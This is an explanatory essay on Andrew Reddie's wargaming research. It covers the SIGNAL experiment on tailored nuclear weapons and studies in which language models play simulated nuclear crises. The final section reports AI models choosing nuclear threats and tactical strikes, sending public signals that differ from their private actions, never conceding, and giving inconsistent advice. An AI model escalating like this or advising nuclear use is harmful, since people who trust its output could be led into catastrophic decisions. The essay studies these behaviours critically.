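# Andrew Reddie on AI, nuclear stability, arms control and wargaming

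## Andrew Reddie and the case for treating wargames as experiments

Andrew W. Reddie is a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), change the risk of war between nuclear-armed states. Much of Reddie's work concerns how to learn anything reliable about nuclear war, which has almost no history to study. With colleagues at Berkeley and at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Reddie has proposed running wargames as controlled experiments. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions under rules and face the consequences.

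Reddie holds a master's degree in international relations from Oxford and a 2019 doctorate from Berkeley. *Andrew Reddie*, a profile from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), lists Reddie's current post as associate research professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy, along with non-resident fellowships at two weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. The Federation of American Scientists' staff page, *Andrew W. Reddie*, also lists Reddie as the federation's senior advisor for global risk and AI.

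Reddie also founded and directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which was in operation by March 2023. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, gave it $1.86 million in seed money. In *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, Founders Pledge says it made the grant because risks from new military technology are neglected and the lab is free to criticise government programmes. It cites the example of Reddie's work on the hypersonic missile "arms race", in which he faults policymakers for exaggerating what the missiles can do. The lab's faculty directors at the launch included Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Michael Nacht, a former assistant secretary of defense who co-wrote several of the wargaming papers. Besides research, the lab runs crisis exercises for US military and government security officials, according to the Berkeley Institute for Security and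 Governance's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024).

### A subject without a record

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Strategists still have to judge whether a new weapon or new software would weaken strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. They worry about escalation, a rise in the violence or stakes of a conflict, and above all about crossing the nuclear threshold, the point at which a conflict moves from non-nuclear to nuclear weapons.

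Low-yield nuclear warheads show the difficulty. Some strategists hold that a small warhead deters better, because an adversary will more readily believe a threat to use it. Others hold that leaders will find a small warhead easier to fire. Both arguments are coherent, and Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, point out that without data nobody can decide between them. (Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, is Reddie's most frequent co-author.)

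The usual substitutes for direct evidence also have faults. *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020), which Reddie co-wrote, argues that nuclear crises are too complex to model from first principles and too rare to study statistically. Game theorists mostly analyse two players and a single move, because a third player or hidden information can make the calculation intractable. Historians have plenty of crises to study, but those crises happened without the weapons now in dispute. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) cites a dataset that codes 482 crises between 1918 and 2016. *Wargames as experiments*, a 2019 article by members of the same team, says the First World War can teach us "probably not much" about nuclear-capable hypersonic weapons. Surveys can describe any weapon,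 but respondents face no consequences for their answers.

### Why one game is not enough

Wargames do impose consequences, and armed forces have long relied on them. Prussian officers trained on map games in the nineteenth century, and the US Naval War College adopted the practice in the 1880s. In the 1950s analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied wargames to nuclear strategy but soon disagreed about their purpose. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two RAND divisions that built rival political-military games. One hoped to predict international politics with quantitative methods, while the other wanted to study how people use intuition and judgment.

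The most common form of wargame today is the seminar game. A few teams, ideally of senior officials or former officials, each represent a country. The organisers give them a scenario, and each team says or writes what it would do, usually without a fixed list of moves. A group of adjudicators, the "white cell", then decides what those actions achieve, adds events of its own and opens the next round. The game lasts a few hours or days, and normally nobody plays it again.

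That procedure suits officials who want to think through a crisis, but it yields very little data that an analyst can combine across games. Two seminar games rarely share a scenario and starting conditions, so a difference in outcome could come from almost anything. The white cell's rulings also vary, and they can steer a game towards the result its sponsor would like. Reddie called sponsorship bias the most pernicious flaw in the field in an interview for McBrien, Reddie and Patja's *Wargaming's Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie* (2024), a podcast episode from the national security outlet Lawfare. The record of play is largely talk, which someone must write down and then sort into categories. In the interview, Reddie gave the example of a Taiwan game that made headlines with, as Reddie recalled, 30,000 casualties. Critics immediately called the number too high and too low. One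 playing cannot show whether 30,000 is the minimum, the average or the worst case.

### The 2018 proposal

Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues set out their alternative in *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science* in 2018. They observe that cheap game-building software and cloud computing have made it possible to run games with very large numbers of players. Researchers can combine those tools with experimental methods from the social sciences to build large datasets of human decisions that others can replicate and analyse. The team's later papers specify the conditions such a game has to meet.

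A wargame used as an experiment has to be repeatable, with the same rules and starting position each time. Chance and temperament affect every crisis, so a single game shows only one possible outcome, and researchers need many games to learn how likely each outcome is. Suppose players cross the nuclear threshold in half of all games, and researchers want to know whether a new weapon changes that share. With 100 games played with the weapon and 100 without, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be luck by the usual 95% standard. With 1,000 games of each kind, a gap of 4 or 5 points would be detectable.

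The two versions must also differ in only one thing. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) uses hypersonic missiles as an example. Researchers would run one set of games in which players have the missiles (the treatment) and another in which they do not (the control), then compare how often a nuclear first strike follows. They would assign players to the two versions at random, so that hawks and doves, or veterans and beginners, are equally likely to end up in either. A consistent gap in outcomes would then point to the missiles as the cause.

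Written rules replace the white cell so that experimenters cannot influence the result, and the game itself should record what players do. The team learned the value of such recording with SIGNAL, its own three-player nuclear game. In the board version, players filled in worksheets by hand, and important verbal exchanges could go unrecorded. The online version logs every move and chat message, and also makes it practical to recruit thousands of players.

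Designing wargames as experiments involves trade-offs. Letchford and colleagues concede that SIGNAL lacks the battlefield realism of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar game provides. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way tension between a game's usefulness for analysis, its realism and its ability to hold players' attention. Dice, for instance, make a game more fun but make it harder to tell from the record what players meant to do. Real country names add realism but tempt players to act out a caricature of Moscow or Beijing. Invented countries do not fully solve that problem. SIGNAL players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though the board carried no such labels. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that fixed rules need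 not stifle the improvisation people value in seminar games, citing chess, where strict rules leave plenty of room for invention.

League and Dawson, two Livermore analysts who favour experimental games, report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lack enough control runs or an adequate account of statistical significance. They attribute much of this to a lack of money and time.

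### Who has to play

Three months after the proposal appeared, Oberholtzer, Doll and three colleagues objected to it in *Science*. In *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (2019), they argued that results from players who do not resemble real decision-makers can be statistically significant but irrelevant to policy. Statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap between two sets of games. Running more games with students and online workers measures those groups' behavior more precisely, but does not show whether real decision-makers would behave the same way. PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's educational site, also lists players with the right expertise and demographics among the marks of a good analytic game.

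Reddie and five co-authors replied alongside the letter. Citing that reply, Lakkaraju and colleagues restate the position that whether experts and non-experts act differently is an empirical question researchers should test, not a defect of the method. The team had anticipated the problem in slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2018), where they cited research that found similar biases in politicians and other people. They also said that a comparison between two versions of a game depends less on who plays than a forecast would.

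The argument depends mostly on that last point, which is only partly right. A study has internal validity if it measures cause and effect correctly within its own setting, and external validity if the result also holds outside it. Lakkaraju and colleagues are right that internal validity does not require players to behave as they would in a real crisis, because both groups play the same game. If students use nuclear weapons 20 percentage points more often than generals would, with or without a new warhead in the arsenal, the excess disappears when one version's result is subtracted from the other's. But a general who has spent a career around such warheads may react differently to the new warhead itself, and subtraction would not remove that difference. This narrower objection stands until someone tests it.

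For a 2022 study, political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and ordinary people. He compared how strongly the two groups reacted to the same treatment. Their reactions differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons, and in only 19 (11.7%) after correcting for the number of tests. At first glance, this supports recruiting wargame players online.

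Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result survived many checks, but they also found a reason to rely on it less. They set aside 23 comparisons, such as placebos and treatments with no political content. Of the other 139 treatments, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike. The groups differed in 43% of the cases where the treatment affected the public and in 63% of those where it affected elites. These subsets are small, and selecting for significant effects tends to inflate the differences, so the true rate is probably lower. Still, much of the agreement Kertzer found comes from experiments that had no detectable effect on either group.

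The team's own games provide a little evidence. Reddie and Goldblum recruited their SIGNAL players from a convenience sample, a Berkeley laboratory pool and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They measured expertise by education, occupation and self-reported knowledge, and saw only negligible differences in nuclear use between games with more and fewer expert players. In one of their models, however, each additional player with a national security background was associated with about 40% higher odds of high-yield nuclear use. The tables contain many coefficients, so this result may be due to chance. The larger problem is that these models show whether experienced players use nuclear weapons more often, while the objection is that a new weapon may change their behaviour by a different amount than it changes other players' behaviour. Having a self-reported job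 in national security is also very different from serving in a war cabinet.

Using expert players would not remove every doubt about external validity, either. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945, and points to the political obstacles to using them, which scenarios tend to omit. League and Dawson add that games give players a strong bias toward action. This bias may affect generals as much as students.

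Goldblum and Reddie's 2023 Lawfare article sorts wargames by purpose into teaching, exploration and analysis. Officials and specialists belong in exploratory games. These games can reveal what information a decision-maker needs or which capabilities matter in a given scenario, and they can suggest hypotheses. Testing a claim about cause and effect, such as whether decision-support algorithms in nuclear command make escalation more likely, requires an experimental game with a control. Goldblum and Reddie consider it a mistake to draw causal conclusions from a game built for exploration.

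This division is sensible and gives senior players a proper role, but it does not answer the 2019 letter. It assigns the causal questions to games played mostly by ordinary people, and Goldblum and Reddie leave the influence of player characteristics for analysts to consider "as the field matures". To answer the letter directly, researchers would need to have officials and ordinary people play the same experimental game, then compare how much the treatment affected each group.

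Other researchers have tried to combine expertise with repetition. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report on a cyber-nuclear wargame with 580 players. As Reddie and colleagues describe it in *Wargames as Data*, players with nuclear and cyber expertise spend three hours as members of a national security cabinet. They face a scripted adversary rather than a live opponent, and nothing they do in the first round alters the second.

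Reddie has since moved some way towards the critics. In the 2024 interview, Reddie sympathised with the view that players should closely resemble the people who handle the problem day to day, but said that no three-star general will play a hundred iterations of a wargame, so the field has to find a "Goldilocks" distance from all-elite play. *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, a set of Reddie's lecture slides, lists elite versus non-elite play among the open questions.

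## The SIGNAL wargame and its test of low-yield nuclear weapons

Reddie's team first applied the method to an old dispute over whether small or specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. They built a game for this called SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands). It came out of the Project on Nuclear Gaming, a consortium of Berkeley, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore funded by the philanthropic Carnegie Corporation of New York. Sandia contributed its experience with experimental games and Livermore its knowledge of weapons effects, according to Lakkaraju and Reddie's *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis* (2019). Berkeley students had a prototype of the online version within four months, as Vu reports in *Bringing out the science of wargames* (2019), and the team released the game to the public in May 2019.

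### The dispute over tailored weapons

A tailored nuclear weapon is designed for a particular effect, such as a low explosive yield or an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. The United States once had nuclear torpedoes, artillery shells and land mines. It retired most of these smaller weapons in the early 1990s, and Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* puts the remaining stock at a couple of hundred, compared with a couple of thousand in Russia. The argument over such weapons revived in 2018, when the US Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, announced a new low-yield warhead for submarines, the W76-2.

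Supporters of low-yield nuclear weapons find a threat to use a small warhead more believable than a threat to use a large one. They worry that an adversary might fire a small warhead at a state that has only large ones, betting that nobody will respond with a weapon that destroys a city. Reddie and Goldblum trace this reasoning from Paul Nitze in the 1950s to the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who argues that withdrawing tactical weapons from Europe left Russia with a wide range of options for limited escalation.

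Opponents of low-yield weapons make two arguments. The first is that the taboo on nuclear use may weaken if leaders come to see a weapon that kills fewer civilians as tolerable. The second is that an adversary who detects an incoming missile cannot tell whether the warhead is small or large, and may respond as if to an all-out attack. Vipin Narang, who opposed the new warhead on these grounds, called this the discrimination problem, and Austin Long took the other side. It is also possible that tailored weapons make no difference.

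### How a round works

In SIGNAL, three players each lead an invented country, Green, Purple or Orange, on a map of hexagonal cells. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, so Orange receives extra resources and a bonus point as compensation. Small "minor states" hold oil, iron, food or precious metals that the players need. A game has five rounds, each with a signalling, an action and an upkeep phase. These rules come from Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues' *SIGNAL Game Manual* (2020).

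Suppose Green wants the oil in a minor state allied with Purple. In the signalling phase, which lasts up to five minutes, Green can lay out eight action cards face down, at one coin each, and place twelve tokens on hexes where it might act. The backs of the cards show the other players whether Green is preparing to build, attack conventionally or use a nuclear weapon, but not which card it holds. Green can therefore bluff by putting a token on a Purple city and laying out a nuclear card it does not intend to play. Purple and Orange see these preparations as they happen and can change their own in response. They can also trade, threaten or negotiate in a chat window, but the rules do not enforce promises. Reddie and Goldblum saw players ask for no-first-use agreements and nuclear umbrellas (a nuclear power's promise to protect another state), and break alliances.

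In the action phase the players take turns in random order. On each turn a player either passes or matches one card to one token, pays the cost and carries out the action. If Green sends infantry to seize the oil, the attack has a 92% chance of success, or 42% if Purple has defended the hex. Nuclear weapons always work. A high-yield card permanently destroys the target hex and two neighbours. (The 2023 article gives the number as six hexes, possibly a confusion with the six blast patterns in the manual.) A low-yield card destroys one hex, and an electromagnetic pulse card disables infrastructure in the target and all adjacent hexes until the round ends.

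During upkeep, players collect income, and anyone whose food supply can no longer support their population has to give up towns or bases. Each player then gets back a full hand of cards, including the nuclear ones.

After the fifth round, players score points for their rank on home territory kept, resources held and infrastructure owned. First place on each measure earns two points, second earns one and last earns none. Letchford and colleagues added no penalty for nuclear use because it would have discouraged the behaviour they were studying. A nuclear card costs about as much to play as other military cards, and any further penalty has to come from the other players.

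### What happened in 425 games

Reddie and Goldblum compared 209 control games, in which Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, with 216 treatment games, in which both also had low-yield and electromagnetic pulse weapons. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju report in *Experiences with SIGNAL* (2021) that most of the recorded sessions came from paid participants, though about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public. The game needed three people online at once and often had fewer, so team members on "play duty" logged in when someone was waiting. Players could also replace a drop-out with a computer-controlled player.

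Reddie and Goldblum analyzed only games that lasted at least three rounds and in which no player quit. This is a reasonable way to remove junk, but it could bias the comparison if players in one version quit more often because of events in the game, such as losing a city to a nuclear strike. The totals are similar, 209 and 216, so there is no sign of a large problem.

The study relies on logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the main comparison, the fitted equation is:

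log(odds of nuclear use) = 0.981 + 0.021 × T

Here T is 0 for a control game and 1 for a treatment game. In a control game, the odds of nuclear use are e^0.981, or 2.67, a probability of 72.7%. In a treatment game, adding 0.021 to the exponent gives odds of 2.72, a probability of 73.1%. According to counts calculated from the published tables, players used nuclear weapons in 152 of the 209 control games and 158 of the 216 treatment games. The treatment odds are 1.02 times the control odds, which is the 2% increase that Reddie and Goldblum report.

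The coefficient of 0.021 has a standard error of 0.218, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.45, or from 0.67 to 1.57 in odds ratios. The data are therefore compatible with tailored weapons lowering the share of nuclear games by about 8 percentage points or raising it by about 9. Goldblum told Popular Science that the margin of error was plus or minus 20%, "so we really can't say much". That margin understates the uncertainty, since 20% is roughly one standard error and the conventional interval is about twice as wide.

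Players know that the fifth round is the last, so they can strike in it without fearing retaliation in a sixth. Reddie and Goldblum therefore repeated the analysis without each game's final round. Nuclear use fell to 60.8% of control games and 65.7% of treatment games, again calculated from the tables. The odds ratio rose to 1.24, with a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 1.84, so this gap could also be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points would require about seven times as many games.

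Removing the last round also does not fully eliminate its influence, because a player who expects a free strike in round five has a reason to strike first in round four. Letchford and colleagues considered a random ending, which would have avoided this problem, but chose a fixed one so that the board game would fit into scheduled events.

As a check on the main result, the article also presents models that use the player, not the game, as the unit of analysis, but these appear to add no independent evidence. The player-level model of nuclear use has exactly the same coefficients as the game-level model (0.981 and 0.021), and its log likelihood, a measure of fit, is exactly double. This would happen if each game's outcome appeared in the data twice, once for Green and once for Purple. The alternative is that whenever one nuclear player fired, the other did too. The basic model of nuclear *first*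 use also reproduces the game counts, since every nuclear game has one first user. Its coefficients imply 152 first users among 418 control players and 158 among 432 treatment players.

### Do small weapons replace large ones?

Both sides of the debate expect leaders to use small weapons in place of large ones at least some of the time. The article's tables imply that players used a high-yield weapon in 149 control games (71.3%) and 149 treatment games (69.0%). The odds ratio is 0.90, with an interval of about 0.59 to 1.36, so the game provides no clear evidence of substitution. Players in the control games had only high-yield weapons, yet the tables imply nuclear use in 152 of those games, three more than the number with high-yield use. The article does not explain the difference.

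Players seldom fired only the small weapons. Of the 158 treatment games that went nuclear, all but nine included a high-yield strike. Electromagnetic pulse weapons made up just under 4% of nuclear use. Letchford and colleagues found that players also made limited use of low-yield cards, more often choosing the conventional missile strike, the closest non-nuclear equivalent. A yes-or-no measure could have missed some substitution, in which players fired fewer large weapons because they had small ones.

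In the main model, games with more conservative players have slightly higher odds of nuclear use (a coefficient of 0.083), but in the high-yield model, the coefficient for what looks like the same trait is −0.330 and statistically significant. The two outcomes differ in only about a dozen games, too few to produce such a reversal, so the two tables probably code the variable differently. The link between a national security background and high-yield use also comes from the high-yield model, so it calls for similar caution.

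### The survey

Reddie and Goldblum put the same question to 208 people in a survey experiment for comparison with the game. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional state through an escalating crisis, in which an adversary planned a military base in a neighbouring country, then a cyber attack came from an unknown source, and finally there was a nuclear threat. For half of the respondents, the only nuclear options were high-yield weapons, while the other half also had tailored ones. The adversary had the same types of weapon as the respondent's state. Respondents could recommend as many options as they liked.

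This time the difference was large. According to calculations from the article's tables, 34 of 104 respondents (33%) recommended nuclear use at some point without tailored weapons, and 67 of 104 (64%) did so with them. The article's text gives the coefficient as 1.136 and describes the second group as about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons. The coefficient in the table is 1.316, so two digits were apparently transposed in the text. The correct value means the odds of recommending nuclear use were 3.7 times as high with tailored weapons. Most readers will take "likely" to refer to the share of respondents, which roughly doubled.

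Tailored weapons also replaced some high-yield ones in the survey, but they mostly added to nuclear use. High-yield recommendations fell from 34 respondents to 21, a drop that was only just statistically significant. These figures also mean that 46 people in the second group recommended tailored weapons and no high-yield ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 13 of those 46 would have recommended a high-yield weapon had it been the only kind available, and the other 33 would have recommended no nuclear weapon.

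Most of these recommendations were not first choices. Only 9 respondents without tailored weapons and 16 with them ranked a nuclear option first, a difference that is not statistically significant. Reddie and Goldblum conclude that tailored weapons bring nuclear use into consideration even when respondents would prefer something else. That seems right, but the number of options may be part of the reason. The second group had three kinds of nuclear weapon to choose from and the first had one. If people had ticked each kind independently, at the first group's rate of 33%, about 70% would have ticked at least one. The fall in high-yield recommendations shows that respondents were not ticking at random, so the number of options is unlikely to be the full explanation. A control group with three kinds of high-yield weapon would have helped to separate the effect of tailored weapons from the effect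 of having more options.

### Why the two methods disagree

The 73% from the game and the 33% from the survey measure different things. A game counts as nuclear if either of two armed players uses a nuclear weapon at any point in several rounds, while the survey records one person's advice. Pairing survey respondents at random makes the results roughly comparable. At least one member would recommend nuclear use in about 55% of pairs without tailored weapons and 87% of pairs with them. This comparison still leaves out retaliation, which makes one player's choice depend on the other's. But the effect of tailored weapons in the survey remains large after pairing, far larger than any effect in the game, so the different units alone don't explain the disagreement.

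One likely reason is that survey respondents face no consequences for their advice, while a SIGNAL player who fires a nuclear weapon spends coins and may lose territory on the next turn. Reddie and colleagues note that respondents also tend to give answers that reflect their ideals more than their behaviour. On this view, the game is more realistic than the survey, which exaggerates the danger of small weapons.

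The result may instead reflect a weakness of SIGNAL, which leaves out much of what makes a small nuclear weapon different from a large one. The taboo argument depends on leaders being reluctant to kill huge numbers of civilians. In the game, the population is a number attached to towns and bases, and players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of the games without tailored weapons. If players already feel little reluctance to use large weapons, adding small ones can't reduce it much. Letchford and colleagues also report that some players used nuclear weapons at random or behaved irrationally to provoke others.

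The discrimination problem is mostly absent too. Opponents cannot see a card's yield while it lies face down, but once a player uses the card, they see what it was before they respond, so nobody has to decide what to do about a missile still in the air. A first strike also cannot disarm anyone, because nuclear cards come back every round and no attack removes them from a player's hand. The rules therefore leave out the fear of losing one's arsenal, which is central to strategic stability.

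Because players are scored by rank, destroying a rival's territory can help a player as much as protecting their own, and the worst outcome they face is losing a game. These conditions probably make nuclear use more common in both versions. That would not by itself bias the comparison between them, but a high starting rate leaves less room for tailored weapons to increase nuclear use.

The experiment does not fully test the supporters' argument either, which is mainly about a gap where one side has low-yield weapons and the other does not. The 2023 article covers only games in which Green and Purple have matching arsenals, in both versions of the experiment. The design also included games with unequal arsenals, according to Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta's *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (2023). The treatment may also have changed the number of nuclear weapons as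 well as their type, because the manual's usual set has four high-yield cards and the tailored cards add four more.

### Which conclusions hold up

Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the evidence from both methods gives "limited support" to the idea that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. Their Lawfare article reports "some support" for this idea and for substitution. All of that support comes from the survey. The game estimates also suggest an increase, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect or a modest decrease. Reinhardt and colleagues, who worked on the same project, summarise the game more accurately when they report no statistically significant difference in nuclear use within SIGNAL.

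The conclusion about method is much stronger. The survey's odds ratio of 3.7 has a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 6.6, entirely above the game's interval of 0.67 to 1.57. Researchers would have reported a large and dangerous effect if they had run only the survey, but almost no effect if they had run only the game. This is a useful warning because survey experiments are common in research on nuclear weapons, although the study cannot show which method comes closer to how leaders would behave.

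How fast a game escalates may be a better measure than whether players ever use nuclear weapons. In a preliminary analysis, Reinhardt and colleagues classified each round by its level of conflict and found that games with tailored weapons generally escalated faster once conflict began, while games without them stayed non-nuclear for longer. This fits the slightly wider gap that appears when the final round is removed, but both findings come from the same project's games, so neither independently confirms the other. The team describes the results as inconclusive and only illustrative.

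No other team appears to have published a replication of SIGNAL, although its designers published the manual partly to make one possible. Cost is one obstacle. Reddie told Popular Science that the main aim now was a toolkit for running such games "in the absence of a million dollars of funding". Sandia National Laboratories has been developing software of this kind, called CASTLE. Sandia's later games have moved to other subjects. One of them, Tantalus, came out of a three-year project on whether threats of cyber attack can deter an adversary, according to Sandia's *Researchers develop a tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*. Another, ASSENT, lets NATO staff practise reaching consensus in a crisis. In his 2024 lecture slides, Reddie proposes a game set "Left of SIGNAL", about how states come to acquire nuclear weapons.

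## AI in simulated crises and in nuclear command

SIGNAL was built for human players. Since 2024 several teams have run crisis games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the decisions. The models often threaten or use nuclear weapons, and newspapers have treated this as a warning about what AI would do in a real war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, dispute that reading. (Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.)

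Panda and Reddie accept that such games can teach us about language models, and they praise the best-known example, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, for its design and caveats. But they reject two conclusions that commentators have drawn from it, that AI in military systems will necessarily open dangerous new routes to escalation and that AI players can replace human ones and make wargaming fast and cheap. They argue that both rest on a "category error", because a wargame is a method for studying how people judge and decide under pressure, and a game without people produces data about software instead.

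Payne's experiment addresses only how a model plays a game, not how people decide when a model advises them or how a real nuclear command system containing AI would behave. Headlines tend to merge these three questions.

### Payne's 21 games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

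On every turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides move at the same time. The actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models receive verbal descriptions of them but not their scores. The program also creates accidents by replacing the chosen action with one that is one to three steps more severe. For nuclear actions, the probability of an accident is 5 to 15%. Only the side that suffered the accident learns of it.

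At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of games. (Panda and Reddie mistakenly give 95% as the figure for at least one side.) Tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already severe choices. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

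The 95% figure for tactical use counts a game if either player crossed the tactical threshold. Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, or 32 of 42 chances in total. This may be why *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's own summary, describes crossing the threshold as "less common" than threatening to. The figures also appear to include accidents, since the table lists two strategic wars for GPT-5.2 that it did not choose.

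GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it lost every match against the other two models and used tactical weapons only 17% of the time. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained under one framing may be dangerous under another. That warning is useful for anyone testing these systems, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. With so few games in each condition, the study is closer to exploration than to the controlled experiments Reddie has called for.

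### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie suggest that the models' aggression comes from their training text, an explanation they call plausible but not established. The classic writers on nuclear strategy, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, wrote mainly about threats and resolve. Far less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn from the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie urge strategists to write more about restraint, partly because future models will be trained on what they write.

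They also misstate Payne's hypothesis about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. Payne suggests that this training may explain GPT-5.2's restraint, which the deadlines then overcame. They credit Payne with nearly the reverse, that the training makes models prone to escalate.

League and Dawson, who wrote their article partly as a reply to Panda and Reddie, suspect that the design of the games affects how AI players behave. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and the players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a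 menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the type of move and whether the game sets the goal.

Payne's rules partly support their suspicion. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but a player that makes concessions will usually lose territory, which makes it less puzzling that no model conceded anything. The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 held back for entire games under the same rules and lost.

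The training text can't be the whole explanation either. League and Dawson's players were presumably trained on much the same strategic literature, yet they found peaceful ways out until someone gave them a goal. Both explanations may apply, with an instruction to win leading a model to draw on the material about coercion in its training text.

Small changes to the set-up can also have large effects. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight AI-run nations chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran part of that game with one small model. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls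 how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write private notes on de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Ten runs per setting with a single small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. If fifty extra words can make a model this much less escalatory, other wording might well make it more so.

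### Tests on newer models

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. Each scenario is a single question with fixed options, and the model recommends a course of action to a named state. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

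GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended them in fewer than 2% of its answers here. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged almost 16 turns. A player with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about a quarter of such games. The rest presumably comes from Payne's live opponent, accidents, scoring and scenarios. Neither number measures how ready GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons in general.

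The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since states differ in how early they threaten nuclear use. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would be more consistent.

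An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models with people by giving the same Taiwan Strait crisis to 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models of the time. The rates at which GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose actions matched the experts' rates for only about half of the 21 possible actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Newer models may be better at playing a role, but someone would have to show this before using them in place of human players.

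Panda and Reddie would rather use AI to support games that people play. A model could draft scenarios, prepare answers to players' likely questions, suggest how an adversary might respond, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. League and Dawson agree with all of this, but they would widen the definition of a wargame to include non-human decision-makers. They expect teams of people and AI to make more of the decisions in future, and a game without AI would then misrepresent how a state decides. This seems right, and it makes these mixed teams the most useful thing to study.

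### When a model advises people

The main worry about mixed teams is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Computer Weekly points out that Payne's study did not directly test for it. The harm a model does depends largely on whether officers follow its advice, even when it recommends a nuclear strike, and a fairly cautious model could do great harm if they trust it on the one occasion when it is wrong.

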